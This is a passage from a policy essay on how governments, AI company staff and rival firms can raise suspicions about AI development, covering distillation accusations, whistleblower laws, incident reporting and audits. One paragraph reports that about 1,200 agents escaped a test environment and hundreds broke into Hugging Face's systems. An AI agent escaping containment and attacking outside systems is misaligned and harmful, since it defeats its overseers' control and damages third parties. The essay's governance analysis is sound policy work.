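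The commerce ministry called the claims groundless the next day. It also said that distillation was common practice, including among American companies, accused Washington of double standards, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese firms. But a government that thinks its companies did nothing has little need to argue that the practice is common. The ministry did have a point about the rule. The advisory accused the companies of breaking American firms' terms of use, which are private contracts, and the two governments have no agreement on distillation.

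The advisory contained more detail than earlier American accusations. The Associated Press report on it gives enough for an innocent company to know what to look for in its own accounts, but doesn't mention any records that an outsider could check. The claim about the Chinese government is the weakest part. An American company can see from its logs that thousands of accounts are asking similar questions, and perhaps connect them to a firm in China. But it can't tell from the logs what an official in Beijing knew, so this claim must come from inference or from intelligence that Washington has withheld.

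American companies could probably have shown more of their evidence safely. Suppose a Chinese developer used 20,000 accounts and an American company closed 6,000 of them. The developer already knows which ones stopped working. If the American company gave it a random 500 of the closed accounts, with dates, the developer would learn only that somebody had connected them to it. The company would have to leave out any accounts it was still watching. An innocent developer could search its payment records for the 500 and find none, or discover that a contractor had bought forty of them without telling anyone.

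No public record shows that Washington raised the matter privately before the April memo. In July a source told Axios that the United States had repeatedly raised complaints through the trade channel and given China time to change course, but those complaints concerned Chinese measures against American firms, not distillation (*Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk*, 2026). The September talks could have been an occasion to raise distillation, as Asia Times (2026) expected in July that intellectual property would be near the top of the agenda.

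A private approach might have suited this case, because some of the copying may have been the work of engineers whose managers didn't know about it, and a company can stop quietly. But the agencies also had a reason to publish a cybersecurity advisory, since it let them warn every company with a valuable model what to watch for, which they couldn't do with a confidential note to Beijing. On the day it came out, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". His remark made the charge sound more like a boast about American technology than a request to stop.

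The accusation didn't prevent the AI dialogue, which held its first round within about two weeks. The AI wording that followed the summit doesn't mention distillation. None of the four companies responded immediately to the Associated Press, and there has been no public admission or sign that they have stopped. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, over objections from two Chinese ministries. That rule limits computing power but doesn't directly address copying. American companies can meanwhile close suspicious accounts without China's agreement and without convincing anyone else that they are right.

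### Military channels and the Paris Call

The two countries' armed forces have their own talks, which are older and more regular. On 2 and 3 November 2026, officials from both defence departments held the fourth meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington. Later that month, naval officers met in Shanghai to review the rules for ships and aircraft that come close to each other, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). At the September summit, the governments had also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

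If an autonomous drone collided with an aircraft, these officers would be better placed than trade officials to find out what had happened. But their public agenda covers accidents and misunderstandings, and the reports of the November meetings don't mention AI. An American officer who asked about a secret weapons programme would change the purpose of the talks, and might endanger the discussions that stop ships from colliding.

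Governments also suspend such talks when relations are bad and the talks are most needed. China and the United States signed their maritime agreement in 1998. Meetings stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. China also dropped nuclear arms talks over Taiwan. An AI channel run by trade officials could just as easily be suspended during a tariff dispute.

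On 9 November 2026, a wider group of six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

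Company signatures are useful because the developer will often be the first to know that an agent has misbehaved. If OpenAI had another incident like the one in Australia, it would already have promised to share an alert, whether or not Washington sent one. But China is outside the arrangement and might hear of the incident only through the press. The promise also covers only incidents, so a signatory that suspects somebody of hidden training has no right under it to an answer.

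### Making a channel usable

In *Before the first AI crisis*, an essay for the US Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. Regular meetings would help with suspicions as well as emergencies. If officials speak only when there is trouble, every call is alarming, and the accused government will ask what prompted it. An official who already meets the other side every few months can ask a delicate question among routine ones.

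Each government also has to decide who answers warnings. A Treasury official who receives one at night can't switch off an AI agent himself, so he needs to know whom to call at the company or the cybersecurity agency. His counterpart needs to know that he has the authority to call them. The Standing Consultative Commission had named commissioners on both sides.

LaRoche points out that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and have no common understanding of how to respond. They could start with a narrow test. For example, each might report any agent that has entered a foreign government's computers without permission and that its developer hasn't stopped within a day. This would miss some serious incidents, but if the test were vague, officials could decide afterwards that their own incident didn't count.

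Governments could raise suspicions through a standard form that asks for the minimum an accuser should give, such as the place and the period. The accused government could reply that the activity is its own and has stopped, that it isn't responsible, or that it needs until a certain date to find out. The last option matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because a government may not know what its companies are doing. A standard form would also make a question based on an informant look the same as one based on a commercial satellite picture.

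A form can't supply the missing rule. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China AI dialogue next cover what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on even one such duty, an accuser could ask whether a particular developer had met it. But the duty would apply at release, so it wouldn't cover a model its owner meant to keep secret.

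Sceptics doubt that either side will discuss its most sensitive programmes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even those. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent has warned that the two countries' interests will not always coincide.

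The sceptics are probably right that neither government will volunteer anything about a secret military model. An accuser doesn't always need an admission, since the activity may stop without one, as it did with the Soviet air-defence radar. But the Soviets had a treaty they wanted to keep, whereas China has no comparable reason to stop a training run that no agreement forbids. If an American official asked about one, China might move the work somewhere harder to find.

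## Suspicions raised by AI company staff and rival companies

A government can raise suspicions about a rival through an ambassador, but an engineer who thinks her employer is hiding a dangerous training run has to rely on whistleblower law. A company that suspects a competitor has even fewer options. Most of the relevant laws are new and deal mainly with reports from insiders.

### Telling the company

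California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), these large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or has broken SB 53. The company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it may withhold a report from a director accused in it.

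The report goes to the company it accuses, so the company learns everything in it except who wrote it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* expects that companies will often be able to work that out too, and notes that the law doesn't expressly forbid them to try. The law guarantees the channel only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean a large share of the staff or only a small safety team, and if a company reads it narrowly, fewer people could have written each report. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group.

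An employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but the section protects her from retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" her report. If she reports a sincere hunch with little to support it, she may have no claim under the section if the company identifies and dismisses her.

### Telling a regulator

She can also report directly to California's Attorney General or to a federal authority. Any employee is protected when she reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation of the law, including SB 53. If the danger breaks no law, only the risk staff are protected, and the danger has to be enormous. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the protections don't cover contractors, although AI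 companies often hire them to test models for safety.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models before releasing them, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using models internally. It doesn't require them to announce training runs, so to report a hidden one under this law, the employee would have to find a related violation. For example, the company's framework might promise safety tests during every large run, and she might know that the company had skipped them for this one.

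The European Union's AI Act comes closer. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will reach 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so failing to report a large run can itself be a violation. But the Act covers models for the European market and exempts purely military ones, the models a government would most want to ask about.

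The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among those who may use it. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. The office can also use the tool to ask anonymous whistleblowers questions and receive their answers. An investigator could therefore ask a whistleblower how many people know a detail before mentioning it to the company.

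| Law | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Employees who report violations; risk staff who report catastrophic dangers | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody specifically, though the state's general whistleblower law applies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Staff who report concerns | Signed in July 2026; whistleblower rules start in 2028 |
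| EU AI Act | People who work with AI providers | Tool open; protection from retaliation due since August 2026 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Not passed |

New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before it passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less because the state's general law already covers contractors and reports of serious danger to even one person. In Europe, Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the European Commission's warning that the tool's first users would have no legal protection until 2 August 2026 if they broke a confidentiality agreement by reporting.

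The federal bill would protect people who report security lapses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

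None of this guarantees that anyone will act on a report. The Institute for Law & AI says California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Officials may also not understand a technical report. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, mention that the Attorney General's office had announced plans to hire an AI expert, which suggests that it had little AI expertise at the time. There seems to have been no public enforcement case under the whistleblower section by early December 2026, but outsiders can conclude little from this because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

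### When eight people know

Removing the author's name from a report gives little protection if only eight people know about the training run it describes. The company doesn't need to be certain who wrote it. Suppose one of the eight had argued against the run at a meeting, and managers think she is five times as likely to report it as any of the other seven. They would put the chance that she wrote the report at about 42%, and the chance for each of the others at about 8%. She would be the main suspect even if somebody else had written it. An employee who first raises her concern openly with her manager, as many people would advise, is easier to identify if a regulator later asks about the same thing.

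SB 53 makes retaliation harder for a company to defend in court. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can recover her legal fees if she wins, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues. But an employee who reported anonymously has to identify herself to use these protections. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

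An employee who reports a suspicion can protect herself better by pointing to evidence that many people have seen. Eight people may know what a run is for, but hundreds of engineers may be able to see the schedule that shows which team has booked the chips. If she tells the regulator to ask for the schedule from March to May, the regulator can find the gap itself without mentioning the run's purpose. This takes some skill, and a frightened employee may not think of it, so the regulator's staff should go through the report with her before they contact the company.

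### Asking a rival company

No law obliges an AI company to answer a competitor's question. The main industry body is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. This helps them warn each other about new ways to get past a model's safeguards, for example. But the Forum can't inspect its members, and it has no public procedure for one member to accuse another.

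Government testing institutes test only the models that developers choose to give them, and a company with a secret model won't hand it over. The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by mid-2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* (aicentral). An executive order in June asked developers to submit their models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners, but *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. If an institute started investigating tips from competitors, developers might stop cooperating.

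A company can sometimes raise a suspicion without accusing anyone. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder it hadn't yet identified had broken into its systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that five days later OpenAI announced that one of its own agents was responsible. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that about 1,200 agents had escaped from a test environment and that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. The dates don't show whether the disclosure prompted OpenAI's announcement. Still, publishing the facts of an intrusion lets every developer check its own records, and the victim doesn't risk naming the wrong one. This works only for activity that left traces outside the company responsible, which a secret training run may not do.

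Competition law makes direct questions between rival companies riskier. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. If one company asked another whether it was training a model ten times larger than its last, the answer would reveal the rival's plans and roughly when it might release a product. If both companies then slowed down, a court might question whether they had agreed to do so.

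On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models until safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined the call that day. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an unlawful agreement. Stan (2026) says in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Company lawyers are therefore likely to be nervous about private questions too.

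American officials think the companies exaggerate the problem. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, the acting chief of the Justice Department's antitrust work, as saying that any leading laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". He pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity, under which companies can generally share technical details of threats but should avoid sharing prices, output and strategic plans. By that standard, a company could safely tell a rival that an agent was attacking its servers from certain addresses. Asking the question about the larger model would be much riskier. The statement doesn't settle how companies may coordinate the pace of development. In December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and it had not replaced them by July 2026.

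Most of the proposed safeguards limit how much information companies exchange. Mondaq advises companies to define the purpose narrowly, limit sensitive information and continue to make their own decisions. They can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The obvious way to raise a suspicion is through an intermediary. Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. A rival could send its question to such an evaluator, who would check whether the company had kept a particular safety promise and report only that. The rival would not learn the model's size or release date. However, the evaluator would depend on the accused company for access, and SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation firms from retaliation.

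### Reporting a rival to a government

Many suspicions about rivals will come from people who have changed jobs. An engineer who joins a competitor may know about a training run at her old company, but her new employer could face a trade secrets lawsuit if it used what she told it. She is better placed than her employer to report the run. A 2016 federal law protects individuals who disclose a trade secret to the government in confidence solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

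A company can report what it has observed from outside. California has an online portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents confidentially, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The text of the law doesn't exclude competitors. Whoever files a report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it briefly, and say whether it involved internal use of a model. A rival that has only heard rumours can't provide these details, and a training run in which nothing has gone wrong isn't an incident.

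The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. It doesn't have to reply to a rival or explain why it took no action. New York's law uses the same words about who may report, according to IRMI. Neither law appears to be designed for companies to report on their rivals, since developers' reports are supposed to concern their own models.

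The European Union separates complaints from whistleblowing. A company that builds products on another company's model can send the AI Office a signed complaint about the other company. The European Commission's more general *AI Act Complaints Tool* also requires complainants to identify themselves and describe the alleged violation in detail. This is sensible for companies, because they have lawyers and need anonymity less than an engineer who depends on a salary does. They also have more to gain from a false report, since even an unfounded accusation could delay a competitor's product or worry its investors.

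Requiring complainants to give their names lets the regulator see who would benefit from a complaint, and the regulator can still keep those names from the accused. It could also ask complainants to declare their commercial interests, and refuse to tell them what it finds so that nobody can use a complaint to learn a rival's secrets. EU whistleblower law provides penalties for knowingly reporting false information. Such penalties should be limited to deliberate lies, because a company that risked punishment for an honest mistake would keep its suspicions to itself.

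A company that suspects a foreign rival can usually report it usefully only to its own government. American companies' records of suspicious accounts are the kind of evidence behind the US government's accusations that Chinese developers distilled American models. The government can combine such records with intelligence it can't show the company. But the company then loses control of the accusation, and may not learn how officials used its evidence until they publish the accusation.

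### What the accused company gets to see

Governments argue about whether the accused should see the evidence before answering. Regulators generally handle this in stages. A company under investigation may have to hand over documents without learning who complained, and it sees the case against it when the regulator proposes a penalty. Under the AI Act, the Commission must send a model's developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine. In California, only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This requires a civil action, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026). The company could then demand the relevant evidence and challenge it in court.

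This order protects informants because the regulator, like a weapons inspectorate, can base its case on what a tip led it to find. But an AI regulator may not have enough power to demand a company's records. The Institute for Law & AI says California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, lacks clear authority to make companies change what they are doing.

Under American workplace safety law, an employer receives a copy of a formal complaint by the time the inspector arrives, with the worker's name removed on request. That works well when the complaint is about a missing guardrail that 300 people walk past every day, but in a team of eight AI researchers, the copy could identify its author. Inspectors who enforce the wage laws are more careful. They don't normally say why they have come or whether anybody complained, and they also investigate employers nobody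 has complained about.

Routine audits could similarly let AI regulators check a tip without revealing it. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, and the state's emergency agency and Attorney General will receive the full reports, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Auditors could ask every developer for a list of its large training runs and compare it with its chip usage. They would have to ask every year, whether or not a tip had come in, and they wouldn't need to know about the tip themselves. An innocent company could answer such a precise question from its records.

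These state rules may not last. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal ones (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The bill would also require reviews by independent organisations, so regulators might still be able to ask their questions through an auditor.

An annual audit is too slow for an urgent danger, since a company could complete a 90-day training run between two visits. Regulators could ask for the list of runs every quarter, when California's large developers already send their summaries on internal use. If that is still too late, the regulator has to question the company directly. It should first warn the employee who reported the suspicion, so that she can say which details would identify her and find a lawyer before her managers start looking for her.
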